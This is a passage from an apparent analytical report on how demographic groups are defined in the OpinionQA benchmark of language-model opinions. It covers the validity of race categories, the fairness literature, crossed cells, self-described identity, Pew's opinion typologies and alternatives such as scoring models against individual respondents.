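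This criticism applies to an analyst who compares men and women of the same income and occupation and calls the remaining difference the effect of being female. It also applies to someone who changes "man" to "woman" in a prompt and treats the difference in a model's answers as the effect of sex alone. It does not apply to OpinionQA's "Female" row, which describes women's answers without adjusting for the circumstances of their lives. Religion raises the same difficulty because OpinionQA lists religion and religious attendance as separate attributes. An analyst who compares Catholics and Protestants with equal attendance has held constant part of what it means to be Catholic.

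Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no test for telling constitutive features from ordinary effects, which weakens their argument. Expectations about careers and childcare may well be part of what it means socially to be a woman, but a view on data privacy surely isn't. Comparing men and women of similar age or income can therefore still be informative for most of OpinionQA's topics, though the argument has more force for the benchmark's questions about family life.

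### How fairness researchers choose their categories

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023), Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs counted how often fairness researchers explain their racial categories. They started with every paper from 2018 to 2020 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading conference in the field, and kept the 60 full papers that dealt with both fairness and race. Abdu coded each one line by line.

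| What the papers did | Number |
|---|---|
| Discussed race without defining categories | 24 of 60 |
| Left the categories to whoever used the algorithm | 12 of 60 |
| Used specific categories | 24 of 60 |
| Compared only Black and white people, or close equivalents | 11 of those 24 |
| Gave a reason for their categories | 9 of those 24 |
| Explained how they classified multiracial people | 3 of those 24 |

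The 24 papers with specific categories used 14 different sets, and no set matched the census exactly. Only three papers explained what they did with multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one counted them under "other", and one left them out.

Many of the reasons for choosing particular categories were practical. One team combined race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's office stored them that way. Some algorithms could handle only two groups, which forced researchers to compare "white" with "not white". Another team had no data on race or any similar attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no variable in the file as a stand-in.

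The sample comes from the early years of a single conference, and Abdu and colleagues don't claim that their results apply more widely. Still, strikingly few of the papers that used specific categories (under four in ten) gave any reason for them.

OpinionQA would do fairly well in this count because it prints its categories, though it doesn't explain how it classifies multiracial people. Abdu and colleagues found that fairness researchers made up new lists from paper to paper, which made their results hard to compare. Benchmarks like OpinionQA tend instead to use a list copied from elsewhere, which makes results comparable but spreads any fault in the list.

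Later work suggests that researchers still rarely explain their categories. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, found that they paid little attention to justifying their categories or to how people are placed in them. Mickel proposes a standard document, called a CIRCSheet, for dataset makers to record both. The review by Sen and colleagues, described earlier, also found that many papers didn't list their categories in full.

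Two 2026 papers examine how researchers involve or mention Black people. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) reviewed 91 papers. In 38 of them, Black people appeared as a subset or a comparison group, as they do in OpinionQA. Only four involved Black communities in working out what those communities needed from generative AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to count papers whose titles or abstracts name Black communities. This method makes a large count feasible, but it can reveal little about why researchers chose their categories, since they usually explain such choices in the body of a paper, if at all. Neither paper repeats the method of Abdu and colleagues, so it is unclear whether practice has improved since 2020.

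### Is OpinionQA's race variable valid?

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a systematic way to question a variable. They separate a construct, the idea a researcher wants to measure, from the measure used for it. Income, for example, is a common measure of socioeconomic status, but ranking people by income would place a wealthy artist with low earnings too low. They then ask whether the measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results for similar inputs, and whether it has construct validity, the degree to which it captures the construct, which they divide into seven kinds. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' answers.

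For OpinionQA's race variable, passing each test would mean roughly the following.

| Test | What would count as passing |
|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | People whose identity hasn't changed get the same category each time |
| Face validity | The categories look plausible |
| Content validity | The variable covers what the researcher means by race |
| Convergent validity | It agrees with other good measures of race |
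| Discriminant validity | It isn't just a stand-in for something else, such as age |
| Predictive validity | It predicts relevant things that played no part in the sorting |
| Hypothesis validity | It supports well-founded hypotheses about race |
| Consequential validity | Using it has acceptable effects |

Pew updates its panelists' profiles, so it could check reliability by counting how many change category. Some people change their racial identification within a few years, but they may have come to see themselves differently, which wouldn't make the variable unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about height, since most adults shrink as they age and a good ruler will show it. "Other" is probably the least reliable category, because people move in or out of it whenever they add or drop a second race.

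Respondents' answers in their own words suggest that the variable has good face validity for most people, but it looks less plausible to a Lebanese American who is counted as "White".

Content validity depends on what "race" is supposed to mean, which Santurkar and colleagues don't specify. Jacobs and Wallach accept that people understand race in conflicting ways, and ask only that researchers state which understanding they are using. They also recommend self-reports where possible, which OpinionQA has. Its race variable is quite a good record of how people classify themselves, although it allows only one category per person. It is a poor measure of how other people treat someone, because it contains nothing about what others see.

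Pew could test convergent validity by comparing the category each person ticks with that person's own description. Most descriptions fit the census categories, but a person's description may still fit a different category from the one they ticked. The federal interviews with Afro-Latinos suggest that a person's answers can differ even between two forms.

A measure of race can have discriminant validity and still correlate with other attributes. Jacobs and Wallach expect race and socioeconomic status to be closely related because of structural racism, and would distrust a measure of status that showed no link to race. The race variable's validity would be doubtful if the gaps between racial categories disappeared among people of the same age. OpinionQA's results don't show whether this happens, because they cover one attribute at a time.

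The evidence on prediction is modest, since age and sex predicted answers to Pew's 2025 poll on official race questions nearly as well as race did. The same poll gives some support for hypothesis validity, because among opponents of official race questions, Black Americans raised racial discrimination as a concern more often than White Americans did, as we would expect if they face more of it.

Consequential validity is the hardest to judge. A developer who trained a model to score better on the "White" row would have almost no incentive to improve its match with the Middle Eastern people counted in that row. It is unclear whether any developer has used OpinionQA's race rows this way, but datasets such as SubPOP make it easy to train on survey categories.

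### How benchmarks differ from fairness audits

Some of the fairness critics' complaints concern software or officials that guess a person's race. OpinionQA mostly avoids this problem because its respondents answered for themselves. In US finance, by contrast, companies often use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with some surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in a particular neighbourhood. For someone with that surname and address, the estimated probability of being Black is

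$$\frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 67\%$$

If an audit classifies someone as Black based on a two-in-three probability, it has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Errors are more common for Black people in mostly White neighbourhoods. Jacobs and Wallach warn that inferring race is likely to cause harm even when researchers are careful. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) examined the dispute over such inferences using demographic data volunteered by Uber users.

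Fairness audits also have a legal basis. Abdu and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 papers they analyzed described racial groups in terms of legal protection. If the law forbids a lender to treat applicants worse because of their race, an auditor has a reason to compare applicants by race. No comparable law requires a language model's opinions to resemble those of Asian Americans or Midwesterners, the kinds of groups used in opinion benchmarks.

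OpinionQA's list of attributes doesn't follow US discrimination law, which, according to Hanna and colleagues, protects race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability. OpinionQA omits disability and adds region, income and party. Its choice of groups is therefore less constrained than an auditor's, but it needs its own justification.

### The case for keeping the categories

The best reply to the critics is that nobody can detect unequal treatment without sorting people in some way. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, most of them at technology companies, who worked on fairness or on the rules for using demographic data. Almost all described the lack of such data as a serious obstacle. Their companies usually had users' age and gender, but few had data on race outside hiring,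 health care and some financial services. As a result, most didn't try to test their products for racial bias. A product manager at a social media company recalled that people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

The interviews show how missing data can weaken even a clear rule. US regulations prohibit financial companies from discriminating by sexuality, but one participant said that regulators don't enforce this because they know the data are hard to get. Other participants described companies that avoided collecting demographic data because evidence of discrimination could be used against them in court. Such a company could use a philosophical objection to racial categories as an excuse for not collecting data on race.

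Participants had an interest in getting more data, and Andrus and colleagues found many of them through professional networks, so the sample probably wasn't typical of the industry. Andrus and colleagues don't conclude that companies should simply collect more data. Users may reasonably ask why a company wants to know their race, and some participants thought it wrong to infer race without consent.

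These risks are lower for an opinion benchmark like OpinionQA, because Pew's panelists have already agreed to answer and Pew protects their identities. The argument for keeping some racial categories is therefore stronger for OpinionQA than for a social media company. Leaving race out would not have benefited the people in those categories, and a model that misjudged Black Americans could have gone unnoticed.

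But the reply is a reason to have categories and does little to support any particular list. Anyone who wants categories in order to reveal unequal treatment has just as much reason to want a separate row for Arab Americans. Needing the data also doesn't justify leaving the labels unexplained. One participant, whose company had four gender options, including "unknown" and "custom", took care to tell colleagues that "unknown" didn't always mean a refusal to answer and that "custom" didn't simply mean nonbinary.

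Which dimension of race to measure is also an open question, and Pew could investigate it cheaply by asking panelists once what race most people think they are. A benchmark author could then compare a model's answers to questions about the police with those of groups defined by self-identified race and by perceived race. If the scores were almost the same, self-identified race would be enough for that topic. If they differed, the current categories would be missing something that affects people's opinions.

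## Other ways of drawing the groups

Asking panelists how other people see their race would improve a benchmark only if race helps predict opinions. The same applies to every category a benchmark inherits. Several teams have measured how much these categories reveal about individuals and usually found that it is very little, though this is less damaging to a benchmark than it sounds.

### How much a demographic profile predicts

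In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) used OpinionQA's data to test how well text-davinci-003 could predict a person's answers from different descriptions of that person. For each of 100 respondents per topic, they set aside a fifth of the answers for use in the descriptions and tested the model on the rest.

| What the model knew about the person | Answers predicted exactly |
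|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% |
| Demographics and political ideology | 47% |
| The eight earlier answers most relevant to the question | 52% |
| All of these | 54% |

The model reached 51% with only three relevant earlier answers. It predicted someone's view of a gun law better from their views on two or three other gun laws than from their age, race, income, party and the rest of their profile.

Hwang and colleagues also compared pairs of people with identical demographics. The pairs' agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that a pair agreed on 70% of questions. People with the same demographics therefore often disagree. The figure doesn't measure how much shared demographics contribute to agreement, because people paired at random would probably score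 above 0 too, since some questions have one very popular answer.

They also found that around 80% of pairs with similar opinions had different ideologies. This finding is weaker than it looks, because pairs picked at random would differ just as often if five ideological labels were equally common. On political questions the share was only 60%, so ideology did matter there.

A poor prediction could also be the model's fault, since text-davinci-003 may not have been able to make use of a profile. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Beyond Demographics* by training a model for the task. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings. The model did somewhat better with the rater's age, gender, race and education than with the text alone, and much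 better with only an ID number in place of the profile. The profile added almost nothing for people absent from the training data. Most of the earlier gain had come from raters with a unique combination of traits, whom the model could identify from their profiles.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 5,002 people's judgments of whether online comments were toxic. The model had a separate component for each rater and a shared component for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled the raters into random groups of the same sizes. The model did no better with the real groups than with the random ones. For women, the accuracy score was 62.25 out of 100 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. However, the model had already learned from each rater's other judgments, so a group label could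 add little.

By contrast, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) observed notable effects of gender, race and age on ratings by GPT-4o and Claude. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, they gave the models either demographic details or irrelevant ones, such as a zodiac sign and a house number. But a model told that it is a 45-year-old man can change its rating without getting closer to what 45-year-old men think.

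All these experiments predict individuals, while a benchmark row describes a population. The difference is easy to see with a yes-or-no question and two equally large groups, A and B. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares who say yes in each group and $p$ is the overall share, group membership explains this fraction of the variance in people's answers:

$$R^2 = \frac{(p_A - p_B)^2}{4\,p(1-p)}$$

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that persona variables explained less than 10% of the variance in people's judgments on many language tasks. A share that small can still accompany a 30-point gap between groups, which would be large for a poll. If 65% of one group and 35% of another group of equal size say yes, membership explains 9% of the variance in their answers. With a ten-point gap, such as 55% to 45%, it explains 1%.

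So the evidence counts against treating a label as a stand-in for a person, which steering prompts encourage, but it does not show that benchmark rows are meaningless. Newer work on simulated respondents suggests the same. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, models given only demographics produced answers clustered around the most common one. The answers varied more when models were also given some of a person's survey answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that a model cannot distinguish between people with identical profiles.

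Adding more traits does not reliably help. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe earlier results as mixed and partly conflicting. They say one of the few consistent findings is that the choice of attributes matters and a longer list isn't necessarily better. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant details such as a favourite colour lowered a model's performance by up to 30 percentage points.

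### Crossing the categories

The easiest change is to combine the categories already in the file, so that a table has a row for Hispanic women under 30 in addition to the rows for "Hispanic" and "Female". The researcher still defines the groups, but can now find patterns that are hidden when each attribute is analyzed separately. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example that being a man means different things at different levels of education. Suppose four groups of equal size answer a question as follows, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 50%.

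| | Say yes | Model's alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Men without a degree | 70% | 0.8 |
| Men with a degree | 30% | 0.8 |
| Women without a degree | 30% | 0.8 |
| Women with a degree | 70% | 0.8 |

A table by sex would show 50% for both men and women, and a table by education would show 50% for both levels. The model would score a perfect 1.0 in all four rows, although it is 20 points away from everyone.

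Crossed groups, or cells, shrink quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five races, five income bands and four age bands make 200 cells. OpinionQA's gun poll had 4,168 respondents, an average of about 21 per cell, with fewer in the cells for smaller racial groups. The next table uses 2020 census shares for race and assumes, for simplicity, that the other three attributes divide people evenly. The last column gives the margin of error for a result near 50%, before weighting, which widens it.

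| Race | People per cell, gun poll | People per cell, largest poll (10,221) | Margin of error, gun poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 148 | 13 points |
| Hispanic | 19 | 48 | 22 points |
| Black | 13 | 31 | 27 points |
| Asian | 6 | 15 | 40 points |
| Other | 6 | 14 | 40 points |

Crossing all twelve of OpinionQA's attributes would produce about 83 million cells, which is one for every three American adults.

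A minimum cell size avoids the noise problem by excluding small groups. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested models on combinations of up to eight attributes, using the US part of the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. They kept only cells with at least 100 people. In the first survey, which had 2,594 usable respondents, this excluded any combination covering less than 3.9% of the sample. The rule is sensible for their purpose, but in a benchmark it would remove the minorities for whom someone might want to cross categories, as well as some groups defined by a single category, such as Hindus.

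Statisticians can rescue small cells to some extent by pulling each cell's figure towards what the separate traits would predict. Suppose five of the six people in a cell support a policy, which is 83%, while their sex, race, income and age taken separately suggest 50%. If the analyst treats the prediction as worth 20 respondents, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{6 \times 83.3 + 20 \times 50}{26} \approx 57.7\%$$

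That number comes mostly from the prediction, which assumes that the traits combine in the ordinary way. The researcher crossed the traits to find out whether they do.

The name-tag result implies another problem with very fine cells. If a cell contains only one person, a model that does well on it has learned about that person rather than a kind of person. OpinionQA's data can therefore support crossing only about two attributes, or perhaps three in the largest polls. Researchers should also choose the combinations before looking at the scores, because testing 200 cells at the 5% significance level would flag about ten of them even if no real differences existed.

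### People's own words

Respondents could also describe themselves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Someone could write "Lebanese" or "Afro-Dominican" rather than having Pew's recode decide their category, and a nonbinary person wouldn't depend on the list including a suitable option.

To put the results in a table, researchers must again decide how to group people, such as whether "Salvadoran", "Latina" and "Central American" belong together. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of people's feedback on language models, has a supplementary section headed "Annotating Ethnicity, Religion and Gender", which suggests that even a project built around individual participants required some of this sorting.

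For *Identity isn't everything*, Tomkins, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 Americans and let them name their own subgroups, so a participant could appear in later questions as Salvadoran instead of Hispanic. For the analysis, they merged these subgroups into white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and other. Participants could also enter Middle Eastern or European ancestry, but fewer than 1% did, so the researchers ignored those answers.

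Their more useful innovation was to ask people which of their own categories matter to them. Each participant saw a list of statements built from their own answers, such as "I am Salvadoran" or "My college degree", and picked the three that mattered most and the three that mattered least. Participants also answered other questions, such as how much their own lives would be affected by what happens to each group. Tomkins and colleagues then tried to predict people's party. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a party's members that the method finds with the share of people it assigns to the party who really belong to it.

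| Information used | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Race, age, gender and education | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Eight further categories, such as religion and union membership | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| All of these plus how much each category matters | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Knowing which categories mattered to people made hardly any difference for Black Democrats, whom race alone already identifies well. It helped a lot for people in a minority within their party, such as Hispanic Republicans. Black and Hispanic Democrats were also much more likely than Black and Hispanic Republicans to consider race important to them.

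A future survey could easily keep the category "Hispanic" and divide it into people who say that being Hispanic matters a great deal to them and people who say it doesn't. In Brubaker's terms, this would separate respondents for whom the category is something like a group from those who merely fit its definition. With a benchmark row for each, readers could see whether a model matched the opinions of one set but not the other, which they can't see from a single row.

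People's politics may influence how much their ethnicity matters to them, as Egan's work implies, so splitting a group by how much its members care about their ethnicity would partly split it by politics. There is also no official figure for how many people care about being Hispanic, so a pollster would have nothing to weight the answers against. Tomkins and colleagues' sample was older and whiter than the country, which matters less for predicting individuals than it would for a benchmark's percentages.

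### Groups formed from opinions

If demographic categories predict opinions poorly, a researcher might group people by the opinions themselves. Pew Research Center has done this for years. In 2021 it sorted the public into nine groups by political values and attitudes, looking for divisions within each party.

The typology and OpinionQA use the same poll. According to Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, 10,221 panelists answered the main survey from 8 to 18 July 2021. Santurkar and colleagues give the same dates and number of responses for the political poll in their dataset, from which they took 77 questions. The people in OpinionQA's "Republican" and "Independent" rows for that poll therefore also have a typology group, which the benchmark doesn't use.

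An algorithm forms the groups. Most of Pew's earlier typologies used k-means, and the 2021 edition used a closely related method. K-means treats each person's answers as a point in space. The analyst chooses how many groups there should be, and the algorithm looks for the division that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of person $i$'s answers, $C_j$ is one of the $k$ groups and $\mu_j$ is that group's average. The algorithm starts with provisional centres. It then assigns each person to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until nobody changes group.

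An example with four people shows how much depends on the analyst. Each person answers one question about the economy and one about immigration, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Person | Economy | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 9 |
| Carla | 8 | 1 |
| Dev | 8 | 9 |

With two groups, dividing the four by immigration (Ana and Carla against Ben and Dev) gives a sum of 36, and dividing them by the economy gives 64, so the algorithm chooses immigration. If the analyst adds a second economic question and everyone answers it as they did the first, the economic differences count twice. Dividing by immigration then gives 72, while dividing by the economy still gives 64, so the algorithm groups Ana with Ben instead of Carla, though no one's opinions have changed. Even when an algorithm draws the groups, they depend a good deal on which questions the analyst picks. Pew Research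 Center warns that the choice of algorithm, the coding of the answers and even the order in which respondents are sorted can also produce different groups.

Pew puts people together because they agree, so their agreement is hardly a discovery. Clustering will find groups even where there are none. If answers to a question follow a bell curve with no separate camps, cutting the curve in the middle produces two "groups" whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. A typology has this problem by design, and sorting people by party has it to some extent.

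A benchmark could avoid most of this problem by forming the groups with some questions and scoring the model on others. In the bell-curve example, the two halves would give the same average answer to an unrelated question, which would show that the groups were false. Pew's panel allows such a test because the same people answer many polls, and the typology already draws on interviews with these respondents going back to January 2020. A researcher with access to the linked data could take the groups from July 2021 and compare a model's answers with theirs in OpinionQA's February 2021 poll on global affairs. If the groups still differed clearly in that poll, they would reflect more than the answers used to form them.

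As with ideology, a low score with one of the nine groups shows only that the model disagrees with a certain outlook.

The groups also go out of date quickly. Good Faith Media's *Beyond Liberal vs. Conservative* (2026) reports that Pew has published a new typology, again with nine categories, including "Leftward Progressives". Anyone who had built a benchmark on the 2021 groups would have to either keep outdated categories or switch to the new ones and lose comparability with earlier results. Steering models to answer as members of the new groups would also be awkward, since most current models finished training before the new names existed and would have to infer a group's beliefs from its name.

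### No groups at all

A benchmark could instead score how closely a model matches each respondent and average the scores, so nobody would have to decide who counts as White or where the top income band begins.

Doing so with OpinionQA's formula would reward the wrong thing. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 60% matches the public perfectly. Its alignment with any single person who agrees is 0.6, and with any person who disagrees 0.4, which averages to

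$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

If six people in ten agree with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" scores 1 with those six and 0 with the rest, or 0.60 on average. This is the highest average available, and it gives the minority's answer no weight. With several ordered options, a model scores highest by putting all its probability on the median answer.

Scores for individuals only make sense if the model is given information about each person. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, this information is mainly the person's earlier answers. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) goes further by training models on the task. The model sees some of a person's value statements and has to pick which of the other statements the same person chose. Random guessing succeeds 45% of the time on a coarse version of the task and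 28% of the time on a detailed one. The paper's stated goal is to find patterns in people's values and see how accurate data can make such predictions, and it doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

A value profile, as in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), describes what someone cares about, for example that they put family before career and distrust large companies. One advantage is that the person can read the profile and object to it. But if a language model writes the profile from the person's answers, the model is classifying people. Leaving out someone's religion as unimportant is also a categorisation, and it is harder to inspect than a codebook.

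Kumagae and Kaneko compare a crowd of real respondents with a crowd of imaginary ones produced by a language model, instead of averaging over individuals. They represent each respondent as a point defined by answers to 100 questions and measure the distance from each real person to the nearest imaginary one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances to focus on the people the model represents worst, then divide it by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 means that the imaginary crowd covers the public as well as another sample of humans would.

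| Source of the imaginary respondents | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that also keeps links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The imaginary people in the third row have no coherent views, since their answer on guns is independent of their answer on taxes, yet they resembled the public more closely than the language models' respondents did. They would also do very well on OpinionQA, which scores each question separately. The statistical methods had an advantage because they used the real answers from each cell. Most of the six language models were small. Using larger models, including GPT-5.4, usually narrowed the gap, as did showing a model all its previous answers as the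 same imaginary person, but no setting beat the statistical model in the second row.

Even this method starts from categories, because Kumagae and Kaneko tell the models whom to imitate by sex, age and other attributes. But it suggests that a researcher could first find the respondents whose answers are farthest from anything the model produces, then ask what those people have in common. If many of them were widowed, or Arab American, or never online, that would be a reason to report results for that group separately. The researcher would use categories only to describe failures already found, so the choice of categories wouldn't limit which failures could be found. The survey organisation would probably have to run the search itself, though, because a file with 100 answers per person is easy to match to someone.

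### Asking the people described

Finally, the people in a category could help define it. Santurkar and colleagues took their groups from Pew's file, so no Hispanic or Hindu organisation had any say in the benchmark's categories.

People have more say in the categories used in official statistics. OMB invited comments on its 2024 race standard, and the new Middle Eastern and North African category owes a lot to people who had asked for it over many years. But OMB only consulted the public and drew the category's boundary itself.

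Native American tribes decide who belongs to them. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), a mother challenged a pueblo's membership rule, which enrolled the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. The rule excluded her children, who had grown up in the pueblo. The US Supreme Court declined to interfere, largely because a tribe governs itself. A benchmark that used tribal enrolment would respect the tribe's authority but leave out people who live as members of the community. One that used self-identification would include them, along with others whom the tribe doesn't recognise at all.

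The community could have a smaller role in an opinion benchmark. A pollster might bring together several dozen Arab Americans of different ages, faiths and countries of origin, and ask which differences among them matter on the survey's topics. The participants might say that religion divides them more than nationality, or that recent immigrants and people born in the United States have little in common. The pollster could then base the groups on their answers and let them object before publication.

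This would take months, and the result would depend on who came. Brubaker's warning about leaders who claim to speak for a group applies here, since the people most willing to attend are probably those who feel most strongly that the group exists. It also would not work for every attribute, because some groups, such as families with incomes between $50,000 and $75,000, have no representatives to send.

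### Which authority for which purpose

None of these ways of drawing groups is best for everything, because they answer different questions.

| Who draws the line | Strongest use | Chief risk |
|---|---|---|
| Official standard | Comparing a sample with the population, or one benchmark with another | Slow to change, and open to political pressure |
| Researcher | Testing a particular suspicion, such as that models misjudge people who are never online | Choosing rows that make a result look good |
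| Algorithm | Finding political divisions that party labels hide | Groups that reflect the list of questions |
| Respondent | Describing how people see themselves, or adapting a model to one user | Too many small categories, which a coder then merges |
| Community | Judging whether a model misrepresents that community | Mistaking its spokespeople for all of its members |

A developer who wants to know whether a model has drifted to the left needs party or typology groups, and learns little from results for Hindus. Official categories with large samples are more useful to a company that offers a chatbot to the whole public. If an Arab American association says that the chatbot caricatures its members, neither kind of group helps much, and the company should ask the association which people and which questions it has in mind.

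When two authorities classify the same people differently, a benchmark can often publish results for both versions. It could count the Afro-Dominican respondent both in the "Hispanic" row and in a row for everyone who says they are Black. Rows don't have to add up to 100%, and in OpinionQA everyone already appears under several attributes.

Whoever decides, a benchmark could state for each row how the people got there. For a "Hispanic" row based on Pew's 2019 codebook, the record might look like this:

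| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the categories | Pew, following the census and the federal standard |
| Who sorted the people | Respondents, by saying whether they are of Hispanic, Latino or Spanish origin |
| Rule for mixed or unclear answers | "Yes" overrides any answer about race; a skipped question counts as "no" |
| When people answered | In a profile survey, possibly months before the opinion poll |
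| Number of people | The unweighted count for each poll |
| Words used for steering | The exact text of every prompt that mentions the category |
| Overlap with the opinions measured | None by definition, unlike party or ideology |
| Reason for having the row | For the benchmark's authors to supply |

Most of these entries are easy to copy from Pew's codebook or count in its data, but only the benchmark's developers can supply the steering prompts and the reason for including the row.
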